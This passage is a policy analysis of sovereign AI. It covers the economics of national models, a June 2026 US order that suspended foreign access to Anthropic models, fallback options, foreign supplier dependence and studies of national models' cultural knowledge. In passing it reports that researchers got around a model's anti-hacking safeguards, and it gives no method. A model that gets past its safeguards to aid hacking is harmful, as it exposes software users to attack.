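Supporters of domestic building also object that adoption sends income abroad. Aaronson describes what developing countries pay for AI services as rents, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI revenue to move from labour to capital and towards the countries that build AI. That would particularly hurt governments that depend on taxing wages.

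But paying for a foreign model can leave a country better off. If a firm saves $100 by using the model and pays $20 for it, the country gains $80. A domestic model that saves only $70 would be worse for the country even if all the money spent on it stayed there, and much of that money would probably go to Nvidia. The country would gain only $10 from the foreign model if the supplier faced so little competition that it could charge $90. The objection about income therefore depends largely on bargaining power.

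### Infant industries and the example of Taiwan

Comparing current costs can also be misleading, because an industry may need years of support before it becomes competitive. Economists call this the infant-industry argument, and Taiwan's semiconductor industry is one of the best-known examples of such support succeeding. In 1976 a state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to learn it. When the chipmaker TSMC began in 1987, the Taiwanese government supplied nearly half of its capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. A government that looked only at current costs might have kept importing chips.

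However, Taiwan started with foreign technology and did not try to build every layer itself. TSMC specialised in manufacturing chips that other companies had designed. This fits the World Bank's sequence quite well. The bank's example is Malaysia, which assembled and manufactured chips for decades before a local company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first domestically designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

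Successful industries are also easier to remember than failed ones. France began its Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer industry. Ten years later the plan's main company, CII, merged with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

Economists traditionally apply two tests to infant industries. The industry must eventually survive without support, and its later benefits, discounted for the delay, must exceed the cost of that support. Successful chipmaking does well on these tests because the knowledge accumulates in factories that competitors find hard to copy. A language model can become outdated within a year and has to compete with free foreign models. The experience its engineers gain stays useful for longer, but they can emigrate. A general-purpose national model is therefore a less promising infant industry than a speciality that foreign customers will pay for.

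## How real is the risk of losing access to foreign AI?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the best American models for 18 days, and it made no exception for allies.

### The June 2026 access order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public because attackers could use the same ability. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to press reports collected in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, these countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

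A week later Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted security partners.

At 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, including US residents and its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including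 Americans. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

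The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. There were more than 100 of these companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international security partners could have it.

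OpenAI's newest models were also delayed. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI widened the preview to other countries in early July and released the models publicly on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

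### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreign persons worldwide.

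It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

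The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. An American legal software company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

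Legal doubts about the order offer foreign users little protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court case can take years. The order also required few approvals. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In mid-July the White House was still deciding which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

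### What allied governments changed

Politicians in many countries called the order a wake-up call, but fewer governments changed anything. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model built on technology from the French company Mistral. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Germany's domestic intelligence agency made a similar change. An agency is unlikely to choose such a contractor within four days of the order, so the order probably influenced the announcement more than the decision.

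The EU's technology sovereignty package, with its target of €422 billion in investment, came before the order, though some people have also described it as a response. The Commission presented it on 3 June, nine days earlier (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). An EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI from July is a more plausible example of a response. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, it aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways of getting secure access to advanced ones. That would make access to foreign models more dependable without replacing them.

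Britain and the EU also lobbied for exemptions while the order was in force. Reports at the time indicated that Washington would not grant Britain's request (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this cooperation did not earn the country special treatment.

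### Earlier cut-offs and threats

The United States has restricted chips for longer than models. In August 2022 it told Nvidia to obtain a licence before selling its best AI chips to China, and Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment. These cases show that Washington is willing to maintain a cut-off against a rival for years, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat allies. Chip restrictions also take effect more slowly than the June order, because chips that a country has already installed keep running.

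The export framework of January 2025 came closer to affecting friendly countries. It would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, including Poland and Switzerland, while exempting 18 close partners. Being a US ally therefore did not guarantee an exemption. The Trump administration revoked the framework before companies had to comply, so the caps did little damage.

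American policy can also loosen. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into an export category that it generally reserves for close allies. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, some private AI companies there will benefit only if they get approval through a new process that the government has not yet defined.

A dispute can disrupt a single organisation's use of ordinary software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court. The case shows that sanctions on one official can disrupt an international institution's work, but it is not a clear example of an American company cutting off a whole organisation.

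Two months later, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. The sanctions behind the dispute came from the EU, not the United States. Buying from several American suppliers might not have protected Nayara if they had all interpreted the sanctions in the same way.

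A supplier can also choose to leave a market. OpenAI blocked access to its models from mainland China in July 2024, and Chinese developers, including Alibaba, offered cheap or free usage to customers who switched. This is good evidence that domestic models can replace foreign ones, but China already had several strong developers, and few middle powers do.

### What would a domestic model have replaced?

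In June 2026, the best substitute for Fable 5 was usually another American model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both remained available. A French company that had lost Fable 5 could have switched to Mistral, but Nolan notes that Mistral's models lagged behind American ones. A national model would have been useful mainly to customers who no longer trusted any American supplier.

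Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so foreign teams that already had the older model should have been able to keep it. If the government had withdrawn that too, no middle power could have offered them a comparable model. A domestic capability would thus have been least adequate for security work.

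National capacity would matter much more in a wider cut-off:

| What becomes unavailable | Closest example | What users could still use | What domestic capacity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest American models | June 2026 | Older American models, open-weight models | Little |
| One supplier's services to one organisation | Nayara Energy | Other suppliers | A safe place for data and backups |
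| All American models and clouds | None for a US ally | Open-weight models on local machines | The machines and the engineers to run them |
| New advanced chips | China since 2022 | Chips already installed | Spare stock, but rarely a replacement |

Stanford FSI points out that whether a weaker model is enough depends on the use. A hospital could probably summarise patients' notes with a weaker model for six months, but a cyber defence agency might not manage with one, especially if its attackers still had the better model.

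#### Open-weight models as a fallback

Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded and runs on its own machines. The hardware for a small fallback is not especially expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which barely fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, but serving a whole country would take thousands of such servers.

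The strongest open models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them replaces its dependence on the United States with a milder dependence on China. China could stop publishing new models, but it could not withdraw those already released. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Open-weight models are therefore a better fallback for office work and public services than for advanced cyber defence.

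A fallback also takes preparation. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model, including tools that switch to the latest version automatically. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so staff then have to test the substitute. Without that testing, a ministry that has downloaded a model has a much weaker fallback than it thinks.

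### Can domestic capacity deter a cut-off?

Stanford FSI reports the argument that sovereign AI can deter cut-offs as well as limit the damage they do. A country with a decent substitute would have less reason to give in to threats, so a foreign government would gain less by making them. A country with supply-chain leverage could also threaten to retaliate, though Stanford FSI warns that this may work only once.

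Both mechanisms depend on the foreign government wanting something from the country it cuts off. In June 2026, Washington was apparently not seeking anything from its allies. It cited national security and made no public demands of them, and American users lost access as well. A French or Korean model would hardly have changed that decision. The order also covered citizens of the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the UAE, so their countries' leverage did not protect them.

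Leverage might still have helped to shorten the cut-off, but its effect is hard to separate from the other events of those 18 days. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. American lawmakers questioned the order's effect on American competitiveness in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

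The deterrence argument is more convincing for a trade dispute, in which one government threatens to cut off access to win a concession. No such threat over AI models has become public, so the argument remains largely untested. The supplier may also have its own reasons for restraint. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control may give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less. If American officials agree, they have a reason to avoid another cut-off whether or not an ally has its own model.

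### Is a fallback worth its cost?

A fallback resembles insurance, since a country pays for it every year and benefits mainly if something goes wrong. Its expected yearly benefit is:

probability of a cut-off × length in days × loss per day × share of the loss prevented

Suppose that AI adds $50 million a day to a country's economy, about 1% of South Korea's output. All the figures here are illustrative assumptions. In a cut-off like the one in June 2026, older models remain available, so the country loses perhaps a tenth of that value, or $90 million over 18 days. Losing access to all American models for 180 days would reduce its output by $9 billion.

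The country could spend $50 million a year to keep open-weight models ready on standby machines, or $500 million a year on a national model and a larger data centre. The larger figure is the annual cost of South Korea's planned frontier programme if the government spread its $3.5 billion over seven years.

| Fallback | Yearly cost | Loss prevented in 18 days without the newest models | Loss prevented in 180 days without any American models | Yearly probability of the 180-day cut-off at which it pays for itself |
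|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on standby | $50 million | 5%, or $4.5 million | 40%, or $3.6 billion | 1.4% |
| National model and data centre | $500 million | 5%, or $4.5 million | 60%, or $5.4 billion | 9.3% |

In the first case, either fallback would prevent only a small share of the loss, because users would generally choose an older American model instead. Neither would therefore pay for itself, even if such a cut-off happened every year. A perfect substitute for the newest models would save $90 million each time, enough to justify the cheap fallback but not the expensive one.

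Whether to prepare for the longer cut-off depends mostly on its probability. The cheap fallback is worthwhile if the country expects to lose all American models at least once in about 70 years, and the national programme is worthwhile if it expects this at least once in about 11 years. But for a government that already has the cheap fallback, the national programme would cost an additional $450 million a year and prevent another $1.8 billion of losses in a cut-off, so it is worth the extra money only if the probability is at least 25% a year.

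Past experience cannot show which probability is right. No US ally lost all American models in the four years after ChatGPT's release. The chance of this would be about 66% if the true risk were 10% a year, and 96% if it were 1%. The record is therefore consistent both with a risk high enough to justify a national programme on its own and with one too low to justify even the standby machines.

The loss per day also matters, and it will probably rise as countries adopt more AI. If AI contributed 5% of output instead of 1%, every break-even probability would fall to a fifth of its value, and the additional spending on a national programme would break even at a yearly risk of only 5%. Deterrence would also strengthen the case for a national programme. Each percentage point that the programme took off the yearly probability would save the country another $36 million, which is 1% of the $3.6 billion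 loss that the programme does not prevent.

The calculation also counts the whole budget as insurance. A national data centre can do useful work in years without a cut-off, so a government should count only the cost that this work does not repay.

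## Do national programmes reduce dependence on foreign suppliers?

A national data centre or model is a useful fallback only if its foreign suppliers cannot disable it too. Most programmes still buy much of their technology abroad. Of the more than 170 infrastructure and model projects in CNAS's index, over three-fifths have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those (about half of all the projects) have an American one. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

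These figures are minimums, because some projects do not name their suppliers. They also give a company that delivered a few racks of servers the same weight as one that runs the whole system, so they show how common foreign suppliers are but not how much power those suppliers have.

### Projects with no disclosed foreign partner

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since CNAS first published the index in April 2026. About half of the projects added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. The rise therefore comes mainly from new projects, and it is not evidence that older ones have replaced their foreign suppliers.

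The new projects may use more domestic technology, but governments often announce a data centre before choosing the hardware, so its list of partners may not yet include a chip supplier. For 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputing centre in north-western Spain, CNAS lists only Spanish and EU partners and no chip supplier. The lists can also omit important suppliers. The index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia GPUs. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term, so the 37% probably includes many projects that use American chips or soon will.

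### Base models

Only 25 of the roughly 63 model projects in the index name a base model. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them, and about three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese base models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, according to CNAS. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built AlemLLM with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary model.

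Uganda depends on Alibaba mainly for better versions of Qwen, and it could adapt another company's model by repeating some of the work. Kazakhstan may find it harder to switch suppliers if it needs 01.AI's engineers or its permission to develop the Kazakh model further.

More governments are training models from scratch instead of building on foreign ones. CNAS reports that the number of from-scratch models has roughly doubled every year and that they now make up about 40% of model projects. The exact share is uncertain, because its index lists only 21 from-scratch models, which would be a third of the 63 projects. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

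Training a model from scratch removes the dependence on another developer's releases, but it takes far more computing power than adapting an existing model. A from-scratch programme can therefore reduce a country's dependence on Meta's models while increasing its dependence on Nvidia's chips.

### Four kinds of dependence

A country that buys a machine outright depends on the seller mainly when it needs spare parts or another machine. If it pays for a continuing service, such as a software licence, the supplier can raise the price or stop the updates. Dependence is more serious when the supplier controls the system remotely, because it can switch the system off or change how it works. A supplier that holds a country's data may also have to give it to a foreign government.

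France's Adastra2 supercomputer shows how a national facility can remove some of these dependences and leave others. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine with 112 processors from AMD, which is also American, and a French public computing centre in Montpellier operates it. If French researchers rented the same capacity from an American cloud company, that company could close their accounts and might have to disclose their data. Neither Hewlett Packard Enterprise nor AMD needs to run Adastra2 or hold its data. But France will probably need American chips again when it replaces the machine, and until then it may need its suppliers' help with repairs and software faults.

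According to CNAS, Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has over 4,000 Nvidia GPUs and keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates it. Keeping the data there meets a local storage rule but does not give the emirate day-to-day control of the system.

Even a data centre that the state owns and runs can depend on foreign software, whose supplier can raise prices or, more drastically, cut off access. VMware's software, which lets one physical server do the work of several, is common in French government data centres. The American company Broadcom changed the licensing terms after buying VMware, and some customers' prices rose as much as sevenfold. Emmanuel Marcovitch of the national audit court testified that a multi-year contract limited the increase to 35% for the French state's financial IT agency (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête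 sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026).

### Foreign legal reach over data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), like the CLOUD Act, reaches data abroad. It allows American intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies. In 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French approval. He replied under oath that he could not.

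The final report of the French National Assembly's inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), compiles what the companies have published about such demands. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 requests for user data from the US government, 115 of which sought content stored outside the United States. Three warrants led it to disclose companies' content stored abroad, and one of those companies was European.

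Microsoft says it has never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. Amazon says it has never given the US government any data that belonged to a company or government and was stored outside the United States. If these statements are complete, ordinary criminal investigations rarely affect foreign governments' data.

However, the statements do not cover individual users or metadata such as who wrote to whom and when. American law also lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges. Microsoft received between 0 and 499 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2025, covering at least 33,500 accounts. The published figures do not show how many of these accounts belonged to Europeans.

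The companies also argue that they cannot hand over data they cannot read. A customer can encrypt its data and keep the key outside the supplier's cloud. This works well for stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, for example when an AI model summarises a medical record. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the inquiry that the key is then in the cloud alongside the data, where the supplier can reach it.

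"Confidential computing" is meant to solve this problem by processing data in a sealed part of the hardware that even the cloud company's administrators cannot open. Strubel considers the technology neither reliable nor widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the supplier. He also points out that encryption gives no protection if the supplier cuts off the service.

ANSSI's strictest cloud standard, SecNumCloud, therefore covers ownership as well as technology. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-European shareholder may own at most 24% of it, and all non-European shareholders together may own at most 39%. Non-European subcontractors must have no access to customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service independently.

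### "Sovereign" products from American companies

Three American companies hold about two-thirds of the European cloud market, according to SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's think tank. These companies now sell products that promise customers more control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. Their institute, Stanford HAI, has received money from several of these companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but they say they worked independently. They relied on public announcements and did not test the products.

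Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres that it says a customer can sometimes set up in 90 days. Researchers found them in 25 countries, often in partnership with a national telephone company. Nvidia argues that a local operator keeps the data under local law. This is plausible if Nvidia only supplies the equipment, but the customer still needs Nvidia for upgrades.

OpenAI offers governments access to its models but not ownership of them. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 initiatives in June 2026, about half linked to its Stargate data centres. Governments can have ChatGPT adapted to local needs and store data in the country, but they cannot inspect or retrain the underlying models. They also depend on OpenAI's plans. By July the company had shelved Stargate UK, which Britain had hoped would help provide sovereign computing power.

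The cloud companies' products differ in who runs them. In the simplest, the American company operates the cloud but adds controls over where data goes and who holds the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an admission that the service is still subject to American law despite the controls.

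In other cases, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Orange and Capgemini, also French, set up Bleu to run Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its global network, and only EU residents operate it. But Amazon owns it, so it offers weaker legal protection than S3NS or Bleu.

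The most isolated products run on the customer's own premises with no connection to the supplier's network. Armies and intelligence agencies are the main customers. Many of these systems are secret, and it is unclear how isolated they really are.

The table compares these arrangements with a public supercomputer. The entries are judgements from each design, not test results.

| Arrangement | Needs foreign chips | Needs American updates or support | American company can switch it off | American law can reach the data |
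|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer, such as Adastra2 | Yes | Partly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| American cloud with extra controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless encryption prevents it |
| Local operator with American technology, such as S3NS | Yes | Yes | Less easily | Less easily |
| Disconnected system on the customer's premises | Yes | Yes | Unlikely if truly disconnected | Unlikely if the customer alone holds the data |

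No arrangement in the table removes dependence on foreign chips. A government worried about surveillance could reasonably choose a local operator with American technology, but one worried about a long breakdown in relations with Washington would also need to know how long the system could run without updates.

### Do sovereign AI programmes mainly serve the vendors?

Critics call some of these products "sovereignty washing", meaning they make continued dependence look like independence. Nvidia has promoted sovereign AI since at least November 2023, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that sovereign AI accounts for roughly $30 billion, or 14%, of the company's revenue. Nvidia has a reason to want governments as customers, because the big American cloud companies are developing their own chips.

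Critics also argue that these purchases make it harder to switch suppliers. An organisation that writes its software for Nvidia chips may have to rewrite much of it to use AMD or Intel chips. The main alternatives are also American, so competition between suppliers does little to protect a country from American export controls. CNAS similarly argues that national data centres only shift dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

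Misleading labels on software make the problem worse. France's largest public purchasing body, UGAP, used a consultancy's data to classify software by the location of the publisher's parent company, but its catalogue listed VMware and Zoom as French. The parliamentary inquiry found that American publishers received 79% of 2025 spending on UGAP's 50 largest software suppliers. UGAP's president had put their share of the whole market at 44.5%.

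The vendors say they are meeting real government needs. OpenAI argues that most countries cannot realistically build independent models, so they should aim for access that suits them. Meinhardt and colleagues accept part of this defence. They found that most of the vendors' products help keep sensitive data in the country, and that many give local developers access to GPUs for the first time. Smaller local suppliers also depend on foreign technology, since companies such as Sovereign Australia AI rely on Nvidia chips.

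A programme can increase or reduce dependence, depending on what the country would have done without it. If a ministry would otherwise have rented computing power from Amazon, buying Nvidia machines and running them itself gives it more control, even though Nvidia gets paid either way. If the ministry would not have used AI at all, the programme creates a new dependence, which may still be worthwhile. The vendors' profits are therefore a reason to examine their claims carefully, but not evidence that the customer has lost control.

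### What the French audit found

France has tried for longer than most countries to make its government's computing independent. The Cour des comptes, its national audit court, reported on the results in *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (October 2025). The audit covered civilian government IT in general, but AI services use the same data centres, clouds and procurement rules.

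The auditors found that the state still hosts most of its specialised applications in its own data centres, but it depends almost entirely on American and Asian hardware, and on software publishers that can change their terms. No costed strategy covered all the ministries, and each ministry could largely decide which data needed protection. The education ministry, for example, put staff records on a service from an American-owned company. It argued that a leak would not cause the kind of serious harm that makes a sovereign cloud compulsory.

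France had also built two government clouds, Nubo at the finance ministry and Pi at the interior ministry, which other departments barely used. Nubo cost €55 million over nine years, while the state spends about €3 billion a year on IT. The auditors blamed unsuitable prices and a limited range of services, including limited capacity to use AI. They recommended bringing the two clouds closer together. Building the clouds did not by itself reduce dependence much, because departments still had to choose to use them.

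Buying a sovereign service from a private company costs more. The auditors estimated that operating costs are 25% to 40% higher for a SecNumCloud service than for an ordinary cloud, not counting the cost of moving existing applications. These services also offered fewer functions than the American clouds.

Choosing the more capable supplier can slow a project down. In 2019 France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud because it was quick to set up. Organisations that held health data distrusted the arrangement, and legal challenges and the data protection authority's objections blocked the transfer of a full copy of the main health database. Partly for this reason, researchers waited 18 months on average for data. Auditors concluded that a less powerful sovereign platform would probably have been adopted more smoothly. They advised ministries to buy the performance they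 need instead of the best available.

### Measuring independence by the cost of leaving

CNAS's index shows who supplies a project, but not how hard it would be to replace them. Belli (2026) argues in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* that countries should treat sovereignty as a practical capacity rather than full control of the stack. One measure of that capacity is how long it would take to change supplier and how much it would cost.

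According to French audits, officials estimated in 2022 that moving the state's procurement platform, Place, to a SecNumCloud host would take about 20 months and 1,500 to 2,000 days of work, or roughly seven to nine years of one person's time. Place already had a French host, so the estimate reflects the work of moving a complex system, not of leaving an American company.

The state's accounting system, Chorus, runs on software from the German company SAP. When a new version forced a major migration, officials found that switching to another vendor would cost 110% to 160% more, or an extra €64 million. The obstacles to leaving a supplier were moving the data, rebuilding connections to other systems and finding people with the right skills. Marcovitch told the inquiry that his team had found no contracts with financial penalties for leaving. A European supplier can therefore be as hard to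 leave as an American one, though it does not create the same exposure to American law.

The cost of leaving also limits how much a supplier can raise its prices:

highest yearly price rise a customer would accept ≈ extra cost of switching ÷ years it expects to keep the system

If the French state expected to keep Chorus for eight years, SAP could in theory charge it up to €8 million more each year before switching became cheaper than staying. A programme that halved the switching cost, for example by requiring standard data formats, would halve that maximum even if the state never changed supplier.

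If a foreign supplier suddenly cuts off service, time matters more than money. A government could compare how long each essential system would work without its supplier with how long a replacement would take. If Place could run for six months without its host's support but needed 20 months to move, the gap would be 14 months. A national data centre with spare machines would shorten the gap only if staff had already prepared the software to run there.

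The health data platform is now testing such estimates. In February 2026 the French government decided to move the platform directly to a sovereign host. It chose the French company Scaleway from eight bidders, none of which met all 350 requirements. The platform also asked bidders whether they could keep the service running securely if a non-European supplier withdrew its support.

As of July, the managers expected the new infrastructure to be ready by the end of 2026 or early 2027. They planned to keep the Microsoft version running for another 12 to 18 months while about 250 research projects moved across. They expected to pay Microsoft no exit fee and to keep all their data and code, so most of the extra cost would come from running two platforms at once.

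## Do national models serve local users better and safely?

National models from 2024 mostly did not know their country's language, history and manners better than foreign models did, although supporters often assume they will. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Seoul National University, tested this assumption. Tests from 2026 suggest the same conclusion.

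### The Seoul National University study

Chae and colleagues compared ten models. Two were American (OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3), and the other eight came from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. The researchers called these eight "sovereign" because domestic organisations developed them with local data and presented them as national alternatives. This definition does not strictly require government support.

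Each model answered 787 multiple-choice questions across six languages, with 100 to 227 in each language, and the researchers averaged the results of five attempts. Most questions came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One asked which of four festivals was not a major holiday in Korea under the Joseon dynasty.

Fifteen native speakers, two or three per country, then rated written answers to prompts asking for practical advice, such as what to wear to a Korean wedding. They didn't know which model had produced each answer, and rated, among other things, how well it fitted local norms on a scale from 1 to 5.

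| Language | Home model | Exam score | GPT-4o's exam score | Rating for local norms | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.0% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

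GPT-4o lost only the Chinese exam. Its questions came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba also uses to measure its Qwen models, so Qwen's win may partly reflect familiarity with the test. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2-7B got the same score.

Local training still helped in Korean. Naver's HyperClovaX scored far higher than the large French and Chinese models, which got 57.2% and 55.9%. The three Korean raters also gave HyperClovaX a higher mark than GPT-4o for fit with local culture (4.7 against 4.3) when the models continued a passage from a Korean novel. A Korean who could not use GPT-4o would therefore have had good reason to choose HyperClovaX.

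The Thai and Norwegian results look worse than they are, because both home models have only 8 billion parameters. Their developers adapted them from Llama 3 8B, so that model is the fairest comparison. It scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian, slightly more than the adapted versions, so the extra training apparently added no knowledge measurable by the exam. But raters scored Typhoon's fluency in Thai at 3.0 and Llama's at 1.0, the lowest possible mark, so a Thai user could read Typhoon's answers but not Llama's. The Norwegian model was rated less fluent than Llama.

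These results are limited because exam questions measure knowledge of facts better than usefulness, and two or three raters per country are too few for small differences to mean much. The models also vary greatly in size, and OpenAI and Naver have not disclosed the sizes of theirs. Newer models, both Korean and foreign, soon overtook HyperClovaX in the Korean ranking. LG's Exaone 3.5, released in December 2024 with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 73.0%.

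### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

In October 2026, Seoul National University researchers published a larger test of 9,396 questions in Korean. As 서 (2026) reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, a foreign model came first in all seven areas. The gap between the best foreign and the best Korean model was 3.7 percentage points in basic science, 12.1 points in understanding literature and 23.6 points in common sense and context. If local training gave Korean models a strong advantage, one would expect the gap to be widest in basic science and narrowest in common sense and context.

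The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Korean companies, because it used older models such as SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 instead of the latest ones from the government's competition. Size does not fully explain the results, though, because the best model at following instructions was Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, about as many as the Exaone model in the test.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested 27 local models from nine countries and ten leading global ones. They hid a cultural mistake in an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where the flowers signify death. A model got credit only if it pointed out the problem without being asked. Each country had 100 such scenarios. The best local model, LG's K-EXAONE, managed 30%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76% across ten countries.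 On the Korean scenarios alone, the gap was wider:

| Model | Developer's country | Open-weight | Korean problems noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | No | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | No | 88% |
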